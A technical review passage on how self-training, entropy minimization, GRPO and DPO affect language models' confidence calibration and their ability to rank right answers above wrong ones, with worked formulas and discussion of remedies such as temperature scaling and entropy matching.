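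Temperature scaling often greatly improves calibration but hardly improves selective answering. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, found that scaling with a single temperature cut the ECE of the models' token probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the trade-off between coverage and risk. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) found the same for the confidence that an RLVR-trained model states in its text.

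Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared image classifiers with an ideal ranking that puts every right answer above every wrong one. Temperature scaling lowered the classifiers' ECE but left the gap to that ideal largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging can change the order in which images are ranked.

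Some repairs even damage the ranking. Histogram binning replaces each confidence value with one of perhaps ten fixed values, which creates ties. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), a version of it gave the best calibration overall but lowered AUROC in most cases because of these ties.

### Why a single temperature can change the order

Temperature scaling always preserves the order of the options within one question, so the model's chosen answer stays the same. With three or more options, it need not preserve the order of confidence across questions. Rabanser and Papernot show why by writing the confidence in the top option as

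$$s_T = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j} r_j^{\,1/T}}, \qquad r_j = e^{\,z_j - z_{\text{top}}}$$

where the sum runs over the other options and $r_j$ is the probability of option $j$ relative to the top one at $T=1$. With two options there is a single rival. Confidence then depends only on the gap between two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number cannot change which question has the larger one.

With three options, whether changing the temperature reorders questions by confidence depends on how the two less likely options share the remaining probability. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, one question has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At $T=1$ the top confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first question ranks higher. At $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, and the order reverses. In the second question, one option is almost as likely as the top one and the other has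 very little probability at $T=1$, but the higher temperature makes that unlikely option more probable.

They argue that such swaps are rare because two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't quite follow, because a swap can persist after the crossing. In their example, the curves cross near $T=1.72$ and the pair stays swapped at every higher temperature. The ranking therefore depends on whether the curves cross anywhere between the old temperature and the new one. How often that happens has to be measured, and in the experiments here the effect on AUROC was small. There is more room for such swaps in written answers than in multiple-choice ones, because each token is chosen from the whole vocabulary instead of a few options.

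### Entropy minimization in image classifiers

Image classifiers provide direct evidence that minimizing entropy raises confidence faster than accuracy. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model on unlabeled images while the model is in use, often by reducing the entropy of its predictions, as the TENT method does. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that a classifier's calibration error tripled as TENT adapted it to noisy images, because the classifier became overconfident.

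Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, isolated the rise in confidence by looking only at images whose predicted label stayed the same after adaptation. They tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels, on a set of difficult photographs. Depending on the adaptation method, 61% to 90% of the images kept their label. Accuracy on those images could not change, but average confidence rose by 9 to 30 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 9 to 20.

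Those figures clearly show inflated confidence, but they don't show whether the ranking stayed the same, since some images may have gained more confidence than others. The methods also work differently (one stores features from earlier images), so the result concerns label-free adaptation in general rather than entropy losses in particular. Neither study involved generated text.

### Five rounds of self-training

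Sumit and colleagues measured both temperature and discrimination in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In each round, the model answered 3,000 trivia and search-engine questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its own answers with supervised learning. The next round started from the resulting model. The training used no reference answers and no reward, and the researchers ran the main comparisons with three random seeds.

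They tested the model on 600 multiple-choice exam questions that did not overlap with the training questions. They took its confidence from the probabilities of the option letters, after correcting for its general bias toward some letters.

The original model was already badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.963 but only 57.3% of questions answered correctly. Its confidence had little room to rise, and any training that lowered it would have improved the raw ECE. Sumit's group therefore calibrated the model first by fitting a temperature to half the questions. The fitted temperature was about 10.5, an unusually large correction, and it reduced the ECE on the other half to 0.074. They then kept that temperature fixed and measured calibration drift, which is average confidence minus accuracy after the five rounds.

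Accuracy barely changed, from 0.573 to 0.567. AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.704, a difference within the noise. Calibration drift reached +0.049, so the model, which started out calibrated, had become about five percentage points too confident.

The ranking did get worse at the top. Among the fifth of the questions on which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800, which means 24 errors in 120 questions instead of 16. Average precision, which gives extra weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and this drop was statistically clear in each of the three runs.

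AUROC can miss such a change because it counts every pair of right and wrong answers equally. Average precision is computed from a list of answers ranked from most to least confident. At each right answer, it takes the share of answers so far that are right, and then it averages those shares. For a list in the order right, wrong, wrong, right, AUROC is 0.5 and average precision is 0.75. For the order wrong, right, right, wrong, AUROC is also 0.5, but average precision is 0.58 because the most confident answer is wrong.

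The paper's title is a little too reassuring. Most of the ranking survived, but it got worse among the model's surest answers, which matters to an operator who automatically accepts only those.

Rounding confidence scores can also distort the measured ranking. If the researchers had stored confidence as ordinary rounded probabilities, 283 of the original model's 600 answers would have had a value of 0.999999 or more, and many would have tied. Training that made the model less confident would then have seemed to improve its ranking just by breaking these ties. The researchers instead kept the log-probabilities at full precision and found no ties. An operator can avoid such ties by storing more digits.

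### Why the model became more confident

Imitating its own answers need not make a model more confident. Fine-tuning changes the weights so as to raise the log-probability of each training answer. If the answers are exact samples from the model's own distribution $p$, the average change is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[\nabla \log p(y)\bigr] = \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{\nabla p(y)}{p(y)} = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

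In the sentence about the Bank of Canada, "raise" has probability 0.6. Under self-imitation, a sample of "raise" pushes its logit up by 0.4 and a sample of any other word pushes it down by 0.6, so the average push is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$. The entropy loss in EM-FT, by its formula, pushes the same logit up by 0.23 every time. Entropy minimization therefore sharpens a model by design, whereas self-imitation does so only if something makes the average push nonzero.

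Sumit et al. identify two sources of miscalibration in their procedure. One is top-p sampling, which they used to generate the training answers. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, here 0.95, and discards the rest. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the sampler drops the last one and draws the first 93.75% of the time, so training pushes the first token's probability up. When the top token has a probability of 0.95 or more, the sampler always picks it. That happened at 73% of generation steps in the original model and at 90% after five rounds of training, so truncation had a stronger effect as the model sharpened.

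They also trained on each answer twice per round. By the second pass, the model has already moved towards that answer, so the answer is no longer a fresh sample from the model's current distribution. The second pass moves the model further in the same direction.

The researchers then removed each cause in turn and tracked the token entropy of the answers the model generated for training. Under the standard procedure, entropy fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats over four rounds, keeping about 80% of its value each round. It kept 86% with truncation switched off and 94% when the model trained on each answer only once. Training on half the answers twice, which takes the same number of steps as training on all of them once, kept 88%. Repetition therefore caused most of the entropy loss, and the extra training steps alone do not explain its effect.

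With both changes, entropy stayed flat, moving from 0.292 nats to 0.296 after four rounds. This fits the zero-gradient argument, though it comes from a single run. The same run ended with a calibration drift of −0.073 on the exam questions, meaning the model had become underconfident there. Multiple-choice confidence shifted even though the entropy of generated text was stable, so an operator who monitors only output entropy could miss a change in calibration elsewhere.

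### Restoring confidence by matching entropy

If training has mostly changed the temperature, a new temperature should reverse it. Sumit and colleagues tested a way to choose one without fresh labels, called entropy matching. They recorded the average entropy of the calibrated original model over the exam questions. After each round, they looked for the temperature $T$ that gave the new model the same average:

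$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)\bigr) = \bar H_{\text{start}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the set of logits for question $i$. Entropy rises steadily with temperature, so at most one value of $T$ fits, and a simple search finds it. The method needs no answers to the questions, although calibrating the original model required them.

For every kind of training except label smoothing, entropy matching gave an ECE within 0.010 of the ECE from a temperature refitted with labels. Label smoothing trains the model on softened targets and probably changes the shape of the distribution in ways that a single temperature can't reverse.

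That is a good result for the method, but only weak evidence that it repairs overconfidence, because the largest improvements came from models that training had made underconfident. Replacing half of each round's answers with reference answers left the model with an ECE of 0.192 at the original temperature, and entropy matching lowered it to 0.074. Among the procedures with three runs, only the standard one ended clearly overconfident. Its ECE was 0.090 both before and after entropy matching, and refitting the temperature with labels lowered it only to 0.089. In two runs of the standard procedure on an 8-billion-parameter model, entropy matching lowered ECE from 0.086 to 0.080 and from 0.088 to 0.073.

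Entropy matching also assumes the model should be as uncertain as it was before training. This is reasonable when accuracy stays level, as it did here. But reinforcement learning with entropy rewards can raise accuracy a lot, at least at first, and a more accurate model should be more confident. Suppose a model answers two-option questions with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. If training makes it right 90% of the time, restoring the old entropy forces its confidence back to 70%, which leaves it underconfident by 20 percentage points.

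Jiang and colleagues match entropy separately for each image. If adaptation has lowered a prediction's entropy, their method uses the smallest temperature that restores the original model's entropy on that image. It leaves all other predictions unchanged. On their main version of CLIP, it gave the lowest average ECE of the post-hoc repairs they compared. Because each image gets its own temperature, the method can also change the order of confidence across images. With two classes, it would restore the original model's confidence on every image whose entropy had fallen but whose label had stayed the same. The method requires keeping the original model and running it on every input, whereas Sumit's version needs only one stored average and a set of questions.

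A fitted temperature can also become outdated or fail on new data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models repeatedly revise their own answers, mostly through prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. ECE tended to rise. Calibrating only at the start worked poorly, which makes sense if later rounds shift the confidence again. The paper's abstract favours calibrating after every round, but its results favour calibrating once at the end. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adds that a temperature fitted to one dataset tends to transfer badly to others. Sumit's group fitted and tested their temperature on halves of the same question set, so their results don't show how well it would transfer.

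### Remedies during training

Sumit et al. also tried changing the training itself. The table shows the results after five rounds, averaged over three runs. The first ECE column uses the temperature fitted to the original model.

| Training | AUROC | Accuracy in most confident fifth | Calibration drift | ECE, original temperature | ECE after entropy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.711 | 0.867 | – | 0.074 | – |
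| Standard self-training | 0.704 | 0.800 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Each answer used once | 0.727 | 0.844 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | 0.831 | −0.019 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.831 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | 0.908 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | 0.883 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half reference answers | 0.720 | 0.881 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

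Three of the changes kept the temperature close to its starting value: using each answer once, truncated cross-entropy, and an entropy bonus. Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens the model already gives a probability above 0.9. An entropy bonus rewards spread-out predictions, the opposite of entropy minimization. None of the three raised AUROC by a statistically clear amount, but using each answer once protected the top of the ranking, with an average precision of 0.781 versus 0.741 under the standard procedure.

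Focal loss and training on two samples per question improved the ranking but made the model underconfident. Focal loss multiplies the loss on each token by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\gamma=2$, a token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25 and one with probability 0.9 gets 0.01, so training concentrates on tokens the model is unsure of. Training on two samples softens the model's predictions whenever the two answers disagree, because the model has to fit both.

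Since rescaling can correct underconfidence, the researchers combined focal loss with entropy matching. After rescaling, the AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for standard self-training rescaled in the same way. Before rescaling, the values were 0.742 and 0.704, so changing the temperature reordered some questions but had little effect on the AUROC. It isn't clear that focal loss itself caused the improvement. Training on half the data gave an AUROC of 0.721, and with three runs each, the researchers could not rule out that focal loss works simply by training the model less.

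In the arm closest to a confidence reward, the model trained only on the half of the answers it was most confident about. This arm ended with a drift of +0.046, compared with −0.003 for an arm trained on a random half, and its entropy fell faster. The AUROC values were nearly the same, at 0.725 and 0.721 respectively. This pattern would be overconfidence that rescaling can repair, but it comes from a single run.

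The study is small. It tested the remedies on one 1.7-billion-parameter model, using 600 multiple-choice questions and taking confidence from the option letters. Confidence in free-text answers may behave differently. The researchers did not correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons, and they drew the distinction between temperature and discrimination after seeing the data. Their original hypothesis, that calibration would deteriorate before accuracy, held in only one of three runs.

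The larger problem is that an entropy reward keeps pushing entropy down, while self-imitation alone does not. The small loss of ranking over these five rounds of self-imitation therefore doesn't show how much ranking would be lost in a long run of entropy minimization.

### When the starting entropy is wrong

Entropy matching treats the original model's uncertainty as correct, which it may not be. If Sumit's group had matched the raw model instead of the calibrated one, they would have preserved an average confidence of 0.963 in a model that was right 57% of the time. The methods for image models have the same problem. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) chooses a temperature by comparing an adapted model with the original, and explicitly assumes that the original is well calibrated.

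For longer text, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use a standard that doesn't depend on an earlier model. A model $\hat p$ has calibrated entropy if it finds its own text as surprising, on average, as text written by people:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \hat p(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[-\log \hat p(s\mid x)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p^{*}(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[-\log \hat p(s\mid x)\bigr]$$

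The left side is the model's entropy over whole responses, and the right side is its log loss on human responses, drawn from $p^*$. A model with too much entropy tends to write incoherently, and one with too little tends to repeat itself.

They measured both sides for base models (models without instruction tuning) of up to about 70 billion parameters, which continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. The models' entropy was too high, and the excess grew as the text got longer. A plausible cause is that a slightly odd token makes the next prediction less certain, which leads to more odd tokens. Ahmed and Singh (2026) make a related point in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, that a small error per token can, in the worst case, allow a very large mismatch in entropy over a long response.

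Larger models did only slightly better on prose. Based on the exponents that Cao and colleagues fitted, a model ten times larger would have about 11% less entropy error on the two prose datasets and about 50% less on code. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered entropy but increased log loss on human text. The largest tuned models had too little entropy, although the effect of size varied between model families.

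A fall in entropy is not always harmful. A base model that writes long responses may start with too much entropy, in which case part of the fall is a correction that restoring the original level would undo. In a heavily tuned model, the original entropy may already be too low, and restoring it would still leave the model with too little.

Lowering the sampling temperature also reduces excess entropy, but again raises log loss. Cao and colleagues prove that one can in principle correct entropy without raising log loss, by adjusting each candidate token according to how uncertain the text after it would be. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for each candidate token at each position. Ahmed and Singh developed a faster method that looks a limited number of tokens ahead, and tested it on creative writing, summaries and mathematics.

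Even perfect entropy calibration wouldn't guarantee a useful warning of errors, because it is measured against human text rather than the truth. A model with calibrated entropy can still repeat a common misconception with high confidence.

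## Token probabilities after reinforcement learning

In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The two matched closely before post-training but much less closely after it. Rescaling can often correct that kind of mismatch. It is less clear whether token probabilities still rank right answers above wrong ones after reinforcement learning. Almost all the evidence comes from RLVR or preference training, so it applies only indirectly to label-free entropy minimization.

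### Entropy pressure on top of correct answers

The closest controlled test of entropy pressure comes from Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling 16 responses to each problem and rewarding correct answers. To the GRPO objective they added an entropy term:

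$$J_\alpha(\theta) = J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) + \alpha\,H(\theta)$$

Here $H(\theta)$ is the model's average token entropy, and $\alpha$ is a coefficient that favours spread-out predictions when positive and concentrated predictions when negative. The group compared $\alpha$ values of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, using the same model, data and reward. Entropy collapsed under plain GRPO ($\alpha = 0$) and collapsed further at −0.001. A coefficient of 0.001 eased the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy rise late in training.

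Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally scored higher. Plain GRPO raised the log-probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. The coefficient of −0.001 made both changes larger, and the positive coefficients made them smaller. GRPO had the same two effects on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Training towards low entropy weakened the signal, even at a very small coefficient. But all four runs also rewarded correct answers, so label-free training could affect the gap quite differently.

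Any training that lowers entropy must raise the average log-probability of what the model writes. When a model samples a token from its own distribution $p$, the token's expected log-probability is $\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which is the negative of the entropy. The rise in log-probability is therefore expected. The narrower gap is more interesting because it concerns how well log-probability separates correct output from hallucinations.

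A narrower gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong responses doesn't necessarily make them worse at ranking responses. Suppose right responses have an average log-probability of −0.30 per token and wrong ones −0.50, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. If both distributions are normal, the AUROC is about 0.92. Dividing every log-probability by five shrinks the gap from 0.20 to 0.04, but it also shrinks the standard deviation to 0.02, so the AUROC stays the same. Log-probabilities cannot rise above zero, so some compression is likely whenever a model becomes very confident. Jin and colleagues plotted the distributions but gave no AUROC, so the size of any loss in ranking is unclear. Training also changed which questions the model got wrong, so the wrong responses before and after training come from a different mix of questions.

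Their other runs show that accuracy doesn't depend on the collapse. In one, they switched on an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its value before training. That model finished with an entropy of 0.31 nats and an average mathematics score of 45.4%, compared with 0.018 nats and 45.0% for the matching run without the bonus. They compared right and wrong responses only for the fixed coefficients, so it is unknown whether the bonus also preserved the ranking.

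### GRPO and the ranking of right answers

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) reported AUROC in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on mathematics problems using GRPO and the correct answers. The model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (a drop in standard deviation from about 0.08 to 0.03). This leaves an operator a much narrower range in which to set a threshold.

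Positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248 during the same training because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. An operator who tracked only ECE would have concluded that calibration was improving.

The rise in positive calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362 is an average over five benchmarks in Ma and colleagues' results table, although they describe it as a result on the 2024 AIME. The table's AIME values are 0.431 and 0.505. Under their printed formula, positive calibration error can't exceed ECE, but they report a positive error of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. They probably averaged over only the overconfident answers to calculate the positive error.

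The confidence figures don't fit the table either. For token-based confidence on the 2024 AIME after GRPO, the table lists an accuracy of 42.5% and an ECE of 0.370. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence there can be at most 0.795. The figure of 0.98 must come from a different measure of confidence or a different set of responses. It is good evidence that GRPO made the model more confident, but it isn't the average of the scores used to calculate the AUROC values below.

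| Test | AUROC before GRPO | AUROC after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.743 | 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.750 | 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.796 | 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.832 | 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| Mathematics, average | 0.776 | 0.749 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 0.634 | 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.659 | 0.788 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.802 | 0.821 |

(Ma and colleagues print 0.796 as the first mathematics average, but the five values average 0.776.)

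AUROC fell on four of the five mathematics tests, by about 0.03 on average. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. AUROC rose on the three programming tests, which used a separate model trained on programming problems. The programming results aren't labeled by type of confidence, so they may not describe token probabilities. On this evidence, GRPO made the model much more confident but only slightly weakened how well its confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones in mathematics.

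### Does the objective force a single response?

Ma and colleagues also argue that overconfidence follows from the RLVR objective itself. Expected accuracy on a question is the total probability of its correct responses:

$$J = \sum_{y\,:\,R(y)=1} p(y)$$

where $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Their proposition says that, without an entropy bonus, every optimal solution puts all the probability on one correct response. The proof points out that $J$ is linear in the probabilities, and that a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of distributions, where one response has probability 1.

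That theorem guarantees only that some optimum lies at a corner. If a problem has two correct solutions and the model writes each half of the time, $J$ is 1, its maximum. Any other mixture of correct solutions scores the same. The proposition is therefore false whenever a question has more than one correct response, which is almost always the case with free text. A model may still end up with a single response, but that must result from how training reaches an optimum.

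One such reason comes from the gradient. If the logits of whole responses could move freely, gradient ascent on $J$ would change the logit of response $y$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = p(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - J\bigr)$$

Suppose a model gives one correct solution with probability 0.4, another correct solution with probability 0.2, and wrong answers with probability 0.4, so $J$ is 0.6. The gradient is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ for the likelier solution's logit and $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ for the other's. If training continues in small steps until wrong answers have a probability of 0.04, the ratio between the two solutions' probabilities grows from 2 to about 4.5, even though both solutions are equally correct.

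The KL-penalized optimum from the analysis of majority voting instead multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by the same factor, so the ratio would stay at 2 to 1. GRPO also stops reinforcing responses to a problem once every sampled response is correct, because none then scores above the group's average. Some training procedures tend to concentrate probability on one solution, and how far they do so depends on the update and the length of the run.

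Jin and colleagues found evidence for an explanation of this kind by separating tokens by advantage, which is the GRPO score of the response containing the token. Final entropy fell to 0.015 nats when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, compared with 0.88 nats when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. They reason that likely tokens appear more often in rewarded responses, so training keeps raising their probability.

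Sampling likely tokens more often isn't enough to lower entropy, since the updates in the earlier self-imitation calculation still cancelled on average. Theory from other groups links falling entropy to a positive covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage, meaning that more likely tokens tend to score better. A detector relies on much the same link between confidence and correctness. In Jin and colleagues' runs, however, the covariance tracked entropy changes only weakly. They suspect this is because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one they used.

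Concentration on correct responses also isn't the same as confidence in wrong ones. Ma and colleagues connect the two by arguing that a model's logits change smoothly with the prompt, so a slightly different prompt will also get a very confident response, although the right answer may have changed. This is plausible, but they put no figure on how similar the prompts must be. (They also derive a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration, which motivates DCPO, their method for training stated confidence separately.)

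### Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO by training the released Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each method for 1,600 steps, using 5,000 examples per task. All three methods used correct answers.

Their confidence score depends on the task. For the four tasks with a fixed list of labels, it is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the allowed labels. For school arithmetic and trivia, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and compute

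$$c = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

This is a version of P(True), so on those tasks the score doesn't measure how probable the answer itself was.

| Model | Accuracy, % | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. But compared with the released model, GRPO left average AUROC unchanged and lowered ECE. AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.778 on the four label tasks and rose from 0.822 to 0.851 on the three tasks that use the yes-or-no question. The rise is probably because GRPO also rewarded the model for judging its own answers correctly. The label tasks are the better guide to GRPO's effect on ordinary answer probabilities, and the loss there was small.

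The drop in AUROC after DPO comes largely from arithmetic, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Without arithmetic, the average is 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after it. For arithmetic and trivia problems, the rejected response in each training pair was an empty string, so those pairs trained the model to prefer an answer over no answer. DPO might have a different effect if the rejected responses were plausible wrong answers.

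Overconfidence was severe in both the released and the GRPO-trained models. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to a set of yes-or-no reading questions into ten equal groups by confidence. After GRPO, nine of the ten groups had an average confidence that rounds to 1.000, yet their accuracy ranged from 72% to 99%. Most of the ranking remained, but only in the later decimal places of the confidence scores. This saturation also makes thresholds hard to use. When the released model looked up a document only if its confidence was below a threshold, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate from 25% to only 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%.

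Xie and colleagues therefore recommend supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. They explain that supervised training minimizes the KL divergence from the data to the model, so the model's probabilities come to match how often each answer occurs. GRPO and DPO do not minimize this divergence. To avoid disturbing the model's reasoning, they trained it on its own correct solutions. Its arithmetic accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the dataset's solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

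AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, a large improvement that could not have come from rescaling the old scores with an increasing function. But the fine-tuning data included answers labelled as correct or incorrect, so the model was trained directly on the yes-or-no question. The tests also covered the same tasks as the training, so they can't show whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Xie and colleagues started from the released model, whose developers had finished its training with GRPO, rather than from their own GRPO-trained model. Without a version from before any reinforcement learning, the experiment can't show how much of the damage fine-tuning undid.

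### Low entropy as a trace of training

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so GRPO also sharpens its output distribution on prompts it never trained on, especially those that resemble the training problems. Low entropy may then mean that the model has trained on similar questions rather than that it knows the answer.

Jin and colleagues measured entropy on the text of the prompts. During training on mathematics, it fell further on AIME problems than on prompts from an instruction-following test. They saw the same pattern in Llama. Prompt entropy measures how predictable the question is to the model, so it is only indirect evidence about responses. It was also nearly useless as a sign of correctness. Its average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.07 in the Qwen model.

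Runs with smaller training sets give better evidence. In these runs, narrow, repeated training lowered entropy much more reliably than it raised accuracy. Training on all 17,000 problems ended with a response entropy of 0.118 nats and an average mathematics score of 44.1%. Training on a subset of 616 similar problems ended with 0.024 nats and 45.1%, and a random subset of the same size ended with 0.029 nats and 41.2%. Both subsets left entropy at a quarter or less of the full set's level, but accuracy was one point higher with the first and about three points lower with the second.

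It is harder to tell from entropy whether a model has trained on a particular problem. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, put half of the problems from several benchmarks into the training data for reinforcement learning and then tried to identify them. After training, the model's responses had long stretches of nearly certain tokens, especially on problems it had trained on but also on unseen ones. Perplexity was little better than guessing at distinguishing the two groups.

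Their own method prompts the model for a second, different solution and compares the sequence of token entropies in the two responses. On problems from the training set, the model tends to repeat the same entropy pattern despite the request for something new. The comparison can therefore reveal familiarity with a problem that average entropy misses, but it does not show whether either solution is right.

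Wilson and colleagues found that, in an ordinary batch, most of the change in a model's behavior on a question comes from training on the other questions, which fits the poor result for perplexity. The kind of material a model trained on therefore probably matters more for a detector than whether the model saw a particular question.

Reinforcement learning that lowers entropy in only one subject can make a detector less accurate across subjects. Suppose right answers have an entropy of 0.20 and wrong ones 0.30 in both mathematics and history, so a threshold of 0.25 separates them perfectly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics then lowers the values there to 0.05 and 0.10 but leaves the history values unchanged. Entropy still ranks answers perfectly within each subject, but a wrong answer in mathematics now has lower entropy than a right answer in history. With one right and one wrong answer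 per subject, the AUROC over both subjects falls from 1 to 0.75. An operator could set a separate threshold for each subject if the system can tell which subject a question belongs to.

### When falling entropy means progress

A model can also become more certain as it works through a problem, and several methods use that fall in entropy as a sign that the reasoning is going well. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, set out when this is justified. They look at the entropy of the distribution over final answers a model would give if it continued from the current point in its reasoning. This answer entropy is different from token entropy.

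Let $\delta_k$ be the fall in answer entropy caused by step $k$ of the reasoning, and let $p_k^*$ be the probability of a correct answer after that step. The gain for the correct answer is

$$\Delta_k^* = \log\frac{p_k^*}{p_{k-1}^*}$$

The assumption requires this gain to be positive on average over the steps that reduce entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta_k^* \mid \delta_k > 0\bigr] \geq \varepsilon_k > 0$$

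A model's answer entropy can fall even as the model moves away from the correct answer. In the bridge example, the model gives 1932 a probability of 0.5, 1930 a probability of 0.3 and 1923 a probability of 0.2. If a step of reasoning changes these to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, answer entropy falls from 1.03 nats to 0.61. The gain in the log probability of the correct year is 0.47 nats if the bridge opened in 1932, but −0.69 if it opened in 1930.

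Training can supply the missing link if it ties reasoning steps to correct answers. Fine-tuning on correct worked solutions does this, and RLVR does so in principle. But a reward for low entropy alone favours a larger $\delta_k$ whether $\Delta_k^*$ is positive or negative. This fits the uneven accuracy gains Agarwal and colleagues found across models.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen models on four sets of problems. Along each response, they correlated answer entropy with the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so a positive value means the model became more certain as the correct answer became more likely. On school arithmetic, the correlation was −0.32 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for its instruction-tuned version. For Gemma-2-9B, the values were −0.30 and 0.64. A base model can also have a positive correlation, as the base version of Qwen2.5-14B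 did at 0.78.

The correlation between a model's certainty and its chance of being correct often failed to hold on harder problems. Only one of the sixteen models is labeled as trained with reinforcement learning, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, although it learned by imitating a larger model. Its correlation was 0.80 on school arithmetic but −0.77 on competition algebra, where it tended to grow more certain as the correct answer became less likely. This is the worst case for a detector. One model isn't enough evidence that reinforcement learning was responsible, and several base models also had negative correlations on algebra. Some larger instruction-tuned models still had positive ones, including Qwen2.5-14B at 0.73.

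These correlations describe changes within a response, whereas most detectors compare responses to different questions. The study didn't test models trained with label-free rewards. Based on its findings, an operator could check after such training whether entropy still falls as a response moves toward the correct answer, using problems as hard as those the model will be used on.

### The shape of the entropy distribution

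Averaging token entropy discards information about where the uncertainty falls. A ten-token response with 0.2 nats at each position has the same average as one with 0.05 nats at nine positions and 1.55 nats at the tenth. The second response has high entropy at only one token, which might be where the model invented a name or a date.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tried to recover that information with what they call the Calibrated Entropy Score. They collect the token entropies from responses that contain no hallucinations, and define $F_0(z)$ as the share of those entropies at or below $z$. A new response with average entropy $\bar h$ and maximum entropy $h_{\max}$ then gets the score

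$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar h)\,F_0(h_{\max})}$$

A high score suggests a hallucination. If 70% of the reference entropies are at or below 0.2 and 98% are at or below 1.55, the even response scores 0.70 and the response with the spike scores 0.83. Calculating the score requires only one response and its token probabilities, so the score can vary even on questions where every sampled answer has the same meaning and semantic entropy is zero.

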